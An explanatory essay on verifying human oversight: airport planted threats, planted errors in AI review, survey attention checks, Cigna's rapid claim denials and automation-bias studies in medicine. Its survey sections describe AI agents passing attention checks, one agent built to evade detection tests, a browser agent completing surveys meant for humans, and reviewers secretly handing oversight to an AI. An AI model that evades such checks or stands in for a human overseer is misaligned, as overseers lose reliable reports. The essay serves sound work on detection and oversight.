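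Here s is the scatter of harmless bags divided by the scatter of bags with threats, which is about 0.6 for X-rays. The choice of measure can change which screener looks better. A screener who catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 10% of harmless bags has a d-a of about 2.5, and so does one who catches 79% and wrongly flags 2%, so they are equally skilled. Their d′ scores are 2.6 and 2.9, so an airport that used d′ would wrongly conclude that the second screener was more skilled.

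### Planting errors in the review of AI outputs

A company could test staff who check an AI system's work in the same way, by slipping in either a summary with a wrong figure or a harmful command like the one Anthropic planted in a study of coding agents. The airport research suggests how to design these planted errors.

A planted error has to resemble a real one in every way the reviewer can see. With AI outputs, a missing edit history, an unusual arrival time or a slightly different writing style might give the planted file away. Preparing the whole item in advance, as hold baggage systems do, gives someone a chance to remove such clues. The safest error to plant is probably a real mistake the AI system made in the past, placed in a new case where nobody will remember it.

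The planted error must also be as hard to find as the ones that matter. Airports overestimated their screeners because too many fakes were in plain view. In AI review, automatic checks often remove obvious errors before a person sees the work, so planting such errors would test reviewers on problems they rarely see. Software can now clear simple baggage X-rays too, but the British version of the European Commission's 2015 regulation forbids it to clear an image that contains a fake. This rule guarantees that the fake reaches the screener, but the screener may get credit for finding something the software would have handled.

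A planted error must do no harm if the reviewer misses it. A fake gun disappears from the screen, but a planted fault in a program could end up in the finished product, and a planted refusal could reach a customer. The company therefore needs a way to withdraw planted errors automatically, whatever the reviewer decides, without letting the reviewer tell them apart from real work.

Somebody must also know for certain that the item is wrong, which is easier with a false figure than with an output that may be unfair. The company should also mix in items it knows are sound, so it can measure false alarms and doesn't reward people for objecting to everything.

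The biggest obstacle is that each reviewer sees few planted errors. An airport screener checks thousands of bags in a few weeks, but someone who reviews 40 AI outputs a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, sees only 1.2 planted errors a day on average. Collecting 100 would take 83 working days, or about four months. A team of ten could collect them in less than two weeks, so the company could soon measure how well the group performs. But the group's hit rate might look acceptable even if one of the ten approved everything without reading it.

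Planting more errors would give faster results, but it would make errors unrealistically common and take up more of the reviewers' time with work that has no other use.

Finally, the company can plant only the kinds of errors it has thought of. EU rules require an airport that uses TIP as on-the-job training to have pictures of at least 1,500 different threat articles, and the list of things that can bring down an aircraft changes slowly. An AI system, however, can start making a new kind of mistake after any update, so a high score on last year's mistakes is only weak evidence that reviewers would notice the new kind.

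## Online surveys: attention questions and the programs that pass them

Researchers who run online surveys can't see whether the people they pay are reading the questions, so they also plant tests. The usual one is the attention question, which a person can reliably answer only by reading the instructions. It catches many careless people, but AI programs now pass it almost every time. This matters to anyone who employs overseers, because an overseer can also leave the reading to an AI.

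### A question with a hidden instruction

A typical attention question looks like a question about sport, with a title, a block of text and a list of sports to tick. The text includes an instruction to ignore the list and click on the title instead. Someone who skims the page will miss the instruction, tick a few sports and move on.

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced this type of question in *Instructional manipulation checks*. They first gave a paper version to three groups, mostly Stanford University students.

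| Group | People | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning or considering a degree in psychology, so probably motivated | 336 | 17.5% |
| Not considering psychology, unsupervised | 87 | 28.7% |
| Not considering psychology, supervised | 57 | 14.0% |

They then tested whether people who fail such a question also skim the rest of a survey. They asked 213 people at New York University what they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. Some read that the soda came from a fancy resort, and others read that it came from a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people offer more for a drink from the resort, but only someone who reads where the soda came from can react to it.

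The attention question came afterwards, and 46% failed it. People who passed had offered an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. People who failed had offered $2.43 and $3.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect disappeared in the whole sample, apparently because the careless readers had hidden it. But the answers of the people who failed varied so much that the contrast between the two groups was not statistically reliable.

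In a second experiment, 144 people had to pass the attention question before they could continue. Fifty failed on the first attempt, but after passing, they offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. Their first failure probably came from skimming rather than a lasting difference in how they think about prices. The result also suggests that a test with immediate feedback can make people more attentive.

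People can fail an attention question because they misunderstand it, even when they are paying attention. In *Do Instructional Manipulation Checks Measure Inattention or Miscomprehension?*, Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people as they answered a short attention question and a long one. All 21 passed the short one, but six failed the long one. Some of those six had spent more time and effort on it than other people, so they had probably misunderstood it. Pew Research Center likewise warns in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) that many attention checks miss bogus respondents and confuse real ones.

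A right answer can mislead too, because people who take surveys regularly learn to recognise attention questions. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, about 95% of experienced workers passed the usual long version of the attention question in 2013 and 2014. Only about a quarter passed when the instruction was in a short introduction to an ordinary-looking question. They did much better than students on both versions, so they had not merely memorised a format, but the 95% pass rate overstated how carefully they would read an ordinary page.

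### A program that reads every word

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI program that Westwood built to answer surveys in the role of an invented person. He tested it on 20 attention questions from the research literature, 300 times each, with a new invented person each time. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made none on 18 of the 20 questions.

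Attention questions work on people because some people avoid the effort of careful reading. A language model processes the whole text regardless. In the studies by Oppenheimer and colleagues, between 14% and 46% of people failed the attention question. That question differed from Westwood's 20 questions, but a program now seems at least as likely as a person to answer correctly, so a right answer is no evidence that a person read anything.

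Questions designed to expose machines did no better at detecting the program. One asked humans to type the number 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Others set tasks that AI can do and few people can, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the program declined 97.7% of them.

To save time, Westwood took most of the answers directly from the language model instead of having the program work through a live survey page. The 99.8% therefore measures how well an AI can answer attention questions, not how often it would get through a real survey undetected.

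In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) base their main objection on this gap. They argue that completing a survey from a supplied link is much easier than earning money on a survey platform, where a program would also need an account with a credible history and would have to get past device checks and searches for coordinated activity. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a survey platform. Their point about accounts still holds, but account checks protect surveys better than they protect oversight, because an overseer already has a genuine account that a program could use.

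### How well the defences work

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests for AI into one survey. They ran AI agents through it and had 211 people complete it in person to count false alarms. Five of the tests caught many agents while wrongly flagging fewer than 2% of people. One analysed typing speed, rhythm and pasting. The others used instructions that only software could see, tasks beyond most people's abilities, and an automatic check for robotic browsing. Zhang and colleagues treated anyone who failed at least one of the five as a possible AI.

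| Who completed the survey | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| People, in person | 2.4% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Six agents whose builders had not seen the tests | 100% |
| One agent whose builder knew the tests | 0% |
| Respondents on Prolific | 6.0% |
| Respondents on MTurk | 41.0% |

The agent that went undetected faced only four of the tests, because its builder did not try to evade the browsing check. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fraud of this quality isn't currently profitable, and that researchers should keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

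The cost of running AI agents may not protect surveys for long. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared nine agents, some of which ran on an ordinary high-end computer for the price of the electricity. No single check reliably caught all nine. The agents' written answers differed from people's more clearly than their timing or multiple-choice answers did, but nobody had tuned these agents to avoid detection.

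When few respondents are AI agents, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the respondents flagged are human. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were AI agents, tests that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the humans would flag about 24 humans, or seven in ten of all those flagged.

In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual response times in one of their own datasets pointed to bots. Chetverikov objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that odd timing does not imply a bot. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) that their evidence had been insufficient.

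### How often paid workers use AI

Real people who let an AI do the work they are paid to do themselves are more relevant to oversight. To look for this, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk.

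They could not confirm these suspicions, and people can paste their own writing. Asking wouldn't have resolved the suspicions either, because everyone on Prolific denied using AI, including the 8%.

Other estimates vary widely because they count different things.

- About a third of online survey takers say they have used AI tools to answer questions, according to Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school.
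- In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. That is an upper limit, since people copy and paste for other reasons.
- Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably machine-written, against about 16% of 400 from MTurk. These figures come from a preprint by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

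Prolific paid for Gordon's study and built the detection tool it used. The tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But even with no false alarms in 124 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, so false alarms could account for all of the 1%. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

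All three studies that compared MTurk with other platforms found far more suspicious responses on MTurk. These responses may not all come from AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people abroad who knew little English and were filling in surveys for money.

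Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use it, suspected use fell from four people to none, which is too small a change to rule out chance. On MTurk they blocked copying and pasting. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of people now gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, so the block did not make them pay attention.

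### When the overseer has a stand-in

Suppose Anna, the accounts manager with 60 payments to approve, shows each request to an AI assistant and does whatever it recommends. She stays logged in and still passes every check, but the AI reads the requests for her.

Most survey defences would not catch her. Her account is genuine, so its history looks normal. She doesn't need an expensive agent that imitates human typing, because she can do the clicking herself. She could also pass any test of whether a human is present, such as the visual puzzle in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), which 181 of 182 managers solved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. When a person helped one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, the tests flagged 67% of its surveys, down from 100%, although a flaw in the survey's design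 may explain part of the drop.

People who use AI to answer a survey can also show the usual signs of attention. In the study by Xu and Malkin, suspected AI users spent a median of 10 minutes on the survey, against 6 for everyone else, though that difference was not statistically significant. On one open question they wrote 31 words, against 12, and mentioned four themes instead of one. A manager who judged reviewers by time spent and detailed comments would have preferred the suspected AI users. Even a specific written reason for rejecting an output is much weaker evidence of attention if an AI could have written it.

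Planted errors still measure whether the review catches mistakes, but the AI may now be the one catching them. That could be acceptable to a company that only wants errors caught, and an AI may well catch more than a tired person would. The company could then use the AI openly and measure its performance. Secret use is riskier because the company believes it has an independent human check. If Anna's assistant runs on the same model as the system she oversees, it may miss the system's mistakes for the same reasons the system made them. Planting real mistakes from the system's past work would help reveal this.

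The survey figures don't apply directly to overseers, because the incentives differ. A survey worker earns a dollar or two per task and has little to lose, while an employee could lose a job. But an employee who works through the same queue every day has more to gain from a shortcut. The figures do show that many people will use AI for work meant for humans when it is easy and they are unlikely to be caught.

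A notice that a task requires a human may stop some AI tools. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three commercial browser agents to complete surveys that requested human answers. Google's and Anthropic's agents each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's completed seven of 30. A company could put a similar notice on its review screen, but an assistant could ignore it.

Checks done in person are harder to delegate to a program. A manager could sit with Anna while she reviews a few payments, or ask her that afternoon why she approved a particular one. She may read carefully only while the manager is there, so asking her later is a better guide to her normal work. But even an attentive reviewer can forget one payment among 60, so poor answers mean little unless she gives them repeatedly.

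## Insurance claims: what review times and override rates reveal

Most organisations check on their reviewers using what the software already records, such as how long each item took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the system. They never question reviewers about individual decisions. American health insurers keep such records on the doctors who sign their denials, and in 2023 journalists obtained some from Cigna, one of the largest insurers.

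### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Both figures came from internal company documents.

The doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works in four steps.

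1. The patient's doctor or laboratory sends Cigna a bill, with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that test.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

Former employees said the directors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, whose team built PxDx, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defends PxDx as a way to avoid paying for unneeded care, so he had no obvious reason to make the review sound worse than it was.

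One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that nobody has published the diagnosis codes on the original bill, so the first denial may have been a correct response to a wrong code. A wrong code doesn't explain the second denial, which cited the patient's records.

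### Cigna's reply

In a public statement, Cigna says that its PxDx software exists to pay doctors faster. The software checks claims for about 50 cheap tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that Cigna considers necessary only for certain diagnoses. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests. The software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1% of all claims Cigna receives.

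Cigna says these claims don't need a longer review because the patient has already had the treatment, so nobody goes without care. It says a doctor who entered the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the bill, or appeal, and that doctors in its network shouldn't charge the patient for a denied test. According to Cigna, the software only matches codes and uses no algorithm or AI. Cigna also says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, rejects mismatched codes in a similar way, and that Cigna does more than Medicare because its medical directors review the mismatches. It adds that the savings go to employers and other clients, and that its directors have no incentive to deny claims.

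Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case. They said directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could do so efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

This is a reasonable argument for rules that depend only on codes. Software compares two codes more reliably than a tired doctor, and a doctor who repeats the comparison adds very little. But then it is unclear what the doctor's signature is for. A doctor can improve on the software only by considering what the codes leave out, which takes longer than a second.

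The claim that PxDx exists to speed up payment is also incomplete. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to the PxDx list after an internal presentation estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

### What a time log can rule out

An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or four words a second. At that rate, a doctor could read about five words in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the directors can't have read the patients' files, or even the coverage policies, for most of these claims, though they might have had time to glance at two familiar codes.

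An average could hide a few careful reviews among many instant ones, but it also limits how many there can have been. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. Those 100 hours contain only 6,000 minutes, so at most 6,000 claims can have received a full minute. In general, the share of items that received at least a given time can't be higher than

average time ÷ given time

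| If a proper review takes at least | Largest possible share reviewed properly | Out of 300,000 denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
| 1 minute | 2% | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 1,200 |

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials limits how long the average review could have taken, without relying on timing data. According to the scorecard that ProPublica saw, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim, which is too short to read a medical file.

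Long review times are much less informative than short ones, since a file can stay open while the doctor has lunch. If an insurer responded to a scandal like this by requiring at least two minutes per claim, its doctors could comply by leaving each claim open that long without reading it, and the log would lose most of its value as evidence.

Three further details make the test sharper.

The first question is whether the doctor signed claims one by one or in batches. If 50 denials have the same timestamp, the log may divide ten seconds among them and show 0.2 seconds each, although the doctor may have spent all ten seconds on one claim. A doctor could also read 50 files in the morning and sign all the decisions at noon, so a batch signature doesn't prove carelessness, and an investigator has to find out what happened before it.

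The spread of review times helps show whether a doctor is reading the claims. Claims differ in length and difficulty, so a doctor who reads them will spend more time on some than on others, and usually the most on the longest files. If a rule requires at least two minutes per claim and a doctor takes between 120 and 125 seconds on every one, she is probably just waiting for the time to pass. A doctor who knows about this check could vary her times on purpose, but she would have to match them to the length of files she wasn't reading.

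The best evidence is a list of the documents the reviewing doctor opened. A doctor who never opened the file can't have read it, even if the recorded review time is long. This check works only if there was a file to open. A bill for a routine blood test often arrives as a set of codes without the treating doctor's notes, and a reviewer who wanted more information would have to request it. In those cases, a log of requests would be more useful than a log of review times.

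### What an override rate shows

Insurers also know how often a doctor overrules the system. As with the reviewer who approves everything and is right 99% of the time, a low override rate on its own is compatible with both diligence and neglect. It becomes informative once somebody knows how often the system is wrong, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of times she objects:

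hit rate ≤ override rate ÷ system's error rate

If software wrongly marks 5% of claims for denial and a doctor overrules it on 0.1% of claims, she has caught at most 2% of the errors.

The same reasoning applies to a doctor who never overrules the software. If she would catch 80% of errors when paying attention, the chance that she finds nothing to object to in n claims is

(1 − error rate × 0.8)^n

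If the error rate is 5%, an attentive doctor who catches 80% of errors has only a 1.7% chance of reviewing 100 claims without objecting to any, so a run of 100 approvals is strong evidence that she wasn't paying attention. If the error rate is 0.1%, that chance rises to 92%, and the same run is almost no evidence of inattention.

The published Cigna figures are not enough for this calculation. The scorecards counted denials but not the flagged claims that a director decided to pay, and the system's error rate is unknown. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for that rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reported that after the investigation, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that about 80% of certain other denials, those of requests for advance approval of treatment, were overturned. If 80% of PxDx appeals succeeded, 4%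 of all PxDx denials would be known to be wrong and 1% known to be right. Nobody would have checked the other 95%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

A similar figure is widely repeated about nH Predict, UnitedHealth's software for estimating how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the supposed "90% error rate" is a lawsuit's figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other denials may be much lower. To measure it, an insurer would need independent doctors to review a random sample of denials without knowing the first decision.

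### When the measure becomes a target

An override rate also loses its meaning when a company tells its staff what the rate should be. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, cites internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict. In 2023, naviHealth set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the software projected, and those who missed it risked discipline. If those employees rarely departed from the projection, that would not be evidence that they agreed with it.

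A minimum quota would create the opposite problem. Suppose a company tries to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring every reviewer to overrule 2% of decisions. A reviewer can meet the quota by rejecting every fiftieth item unread. If 1% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, she will reject about 198 sound decisions and two wrong ones. Her override rate will be twice the error rate, but she will have caught only 2% of the errors. The override rate alone wouldn't reveal this, but a second reviewer could by checking whether her overrides were justified.

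Speed targets can push careful reviewers out. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. This work was separate from PxDx, and Cigna tracked the minutes she spent on it. Day says that her bosses threatened in late 2020 to fire her if she didn't work faster, and that some colleagues kept pace by denying requests quickly.

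Day's corrections are better evidence of attention than her review times. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. The mistake would have led to a denial, but Day noticed and corrected it. She couldn't have done that without looking at the details of the case. Because the correction took time, it would have made her look worse on a scorecard that counts only cases per hour.

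### What the courts have decided

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. In ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they describe a violation of the law.

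The plaintiffs say Cigna's policies promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system and signed the denials. The judge rejected that argument, holding that such a promise plainly isn't met when an algorithm makes the decision and a director only "pushes the button".

The patients also relied on a California statute that allows only a competent licensed doctor or other health professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. For this claim, the judge used the time log directly, reasoning that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

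The patients won only in part. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six couldn't sue over PxDx because it had never been used on their claims. Cigna's evidence was that every PxDx denial produces a special letter, and that there were no such letters for these three.

No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate or whether Cigna broke the law. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about review times and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses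 under oath, with the testimony shared with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent everyone in their position, with Cigna responding in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

According to Potter, the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, has also survived an attempt to end it early, and the company has had to hand over internal information. Humana, which used the same software, nH Predict, faces a similar case. The allegations about how the two companies used it remain unproven too.

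### Robo-signing: asking the person who signed

The Cigna witnesses' testimony may matter more than the timings, as testimony did in an American banking scandal in 2010. In many states, a bank that wanted to repossess a home through the courts had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knew the facts of the loan. Some bank employees signed thousands of these, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

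An employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That leaves roughly one minute for each, if he did nothing else. A minute is enough to skim a short affidavit, so the count alone couldn't show that he signed them without reading them.

In June 2010, a lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned the employee under oath in a deposition. The employee admitted that he didn't know what the affidavits contained beyond the borrower's name, the figures and whether he had authority to sign, and that he didn't check that the supporting documents were attached. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other banks halted foreclosures soon afterwards. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

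The lawyer asked about the employee's routine, which the employee could describe accurately even if he remembered none of the individual affidavits. That makes a deposition useful where a manager's question about one decision among thousands would fail. But a deposition depends on the witness telling the truth. It also happens only after somebody sues, usually years later, and most of the homeowners whose papers the employee signed never questioned him.

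### What state laws require of the reviewer

California strengthened its rules with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Other states passed their own laws that year, and two of those laws took effect in 2026.

| State | In force | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 1120) | January 2025 | Only a licensed clinician may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
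| Texas (SB 815) | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland (HB 820) | October 2025 | AI may not deny care or replace the clinician's role in the decision |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment |

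These laws differ in how well they would deal with a system like PxDx. SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software only matches codes. Arizona's law addresses batch signing most directly, because it requires an individual review and forbids the director to rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Nebraska's law is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature gives the denial a second basis even if the doctor read nothing.

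None of the five requires proof that the reviewer paid attention. They don't set a minimum review time, make insurers record which documents a doctor opened, or call for planted errors. California, Maryland and Texas let regulators inspect or audit the software, and Maryland's insurers must report whether they used AI in their denials. An inspector could use these powers to ask for batch sizes, review times and override rates, but would need an independent review of sample cases to interpret the override rates.

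The Texas law avoids part of the problem because a regulator may be able to establish from a system's design that software contributed to a denial, without finding out what a doctor was thinking. But an insurer that keeps its software out of denials still has to employ doctors to make them, and the ban doesn't ensure that those doctors read the files.

State insurance laws also leave out many patients, because federal law generally exempts the health plans of employers that pay workers' medical claims from their own funds, even when an insurer such as Cigna processes the claims. Patients in these plans have to rely on the plan's wording, as the plaintiffs in California did when they pointed to the promise that a medical director would make the decision.

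## Doctors reviewing AI advice: attentive and still wrong

An insurer that could prove its doctors had read every file would still have to show that doctors catch the errors in what they read. Health authorities count on clinicians to do so. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. Researchers have tested whether doctors catch errors by giving them AI advice that contains deliberate mistakes.

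### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

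*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The altered advice suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case.

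| Measure | Sound advice throughout | Errors in three cases | Gap after statistical adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of an error, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in correct diagnoses would have been about 29 points on the other three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

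Nobody measured the doctors' attention directly. But graders scored the doctors on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis and on the next steps they proposed. Giving those answers takes more work than clicking "approve", unless a doctor copied them all from ChatGPT. Some doctors may still have read carelessly, since anyone who compared the ALS advice with the case would have found that the muscle test was missing.

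*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that a doctor can easily look up a cited source, but may have to redo the whole analysis to check whether the AI drew the right conclusion from several sources. It cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

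Every participant in the Pakistani trial had training in AI, so the trial can't support Ashoo's further claim that the training made no difference. As Bihorac notes, nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done.

### Automation bias or just bad advice?

The doctors' errors may not be automation bias. Wrong advice could have misled them as a wrong laboratory result would, without any special deference to machines. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group working without AI, so the difference between its two groups combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

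A 2023 study of 457 US clinicians, led by Sarah Jabbour, did measure unaided performance. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy in diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure fell by 11.3 percentage points, from about 73% to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on raised accuracy only to 63.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

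Bad advice can make doctors less accurate than no advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters if doctors think the advice comes from an AI. The researchers gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

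So I think the objection is partly right. Doctors may be about as easily misled by a colleague's wrong advice as by an AI's.

But a hospital that asks a doctor to check AI advice relies on her to notice when it is wrong. If she doesn't, what psychologists call the failure makes no difference to the patient.

Wrong AI advice misleads experienced doctors too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

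### An AI that failed in stages

Overseers should also notice when a system that used to work breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

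The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience had no detectable effect on the results, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate one.

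There is good evidence that half of the participants kept listening to the recordings. These 24 people had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. Only their final answers got worse. They could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but they gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

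That can be a reasonable thing to do. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right:

- the AI is right and she is wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of all cases
- she is right and the AI is wrong in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% of all cases

She should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements. An attentive doctor who believed the advertised figure would defer to the AI, and in the last block she would have been wrong every time. The participants' ratings fit this explanation, since their confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the AI did.

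### What a first judgement proves

Cognitive forcing techniques are meant to make people think for themselves. One such technique is to have reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. The software shows the case, stores the reviewer's answer, reveals the AI's answer and then lets the reviewer keep or change her own.

This record is much better evidence of independent work than an approval, because the reviewer can't have copied an answer she hadn't yet seen. It also provides evidence faster than planted errors do, since every case counts once somebody knows the right answer. If half the recordings are abnormal, someone who guesses will get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, while a doctor with 80% accuracy will do so about 80% of the time. By comparison, airports needed about 100 planted images for a usable score.

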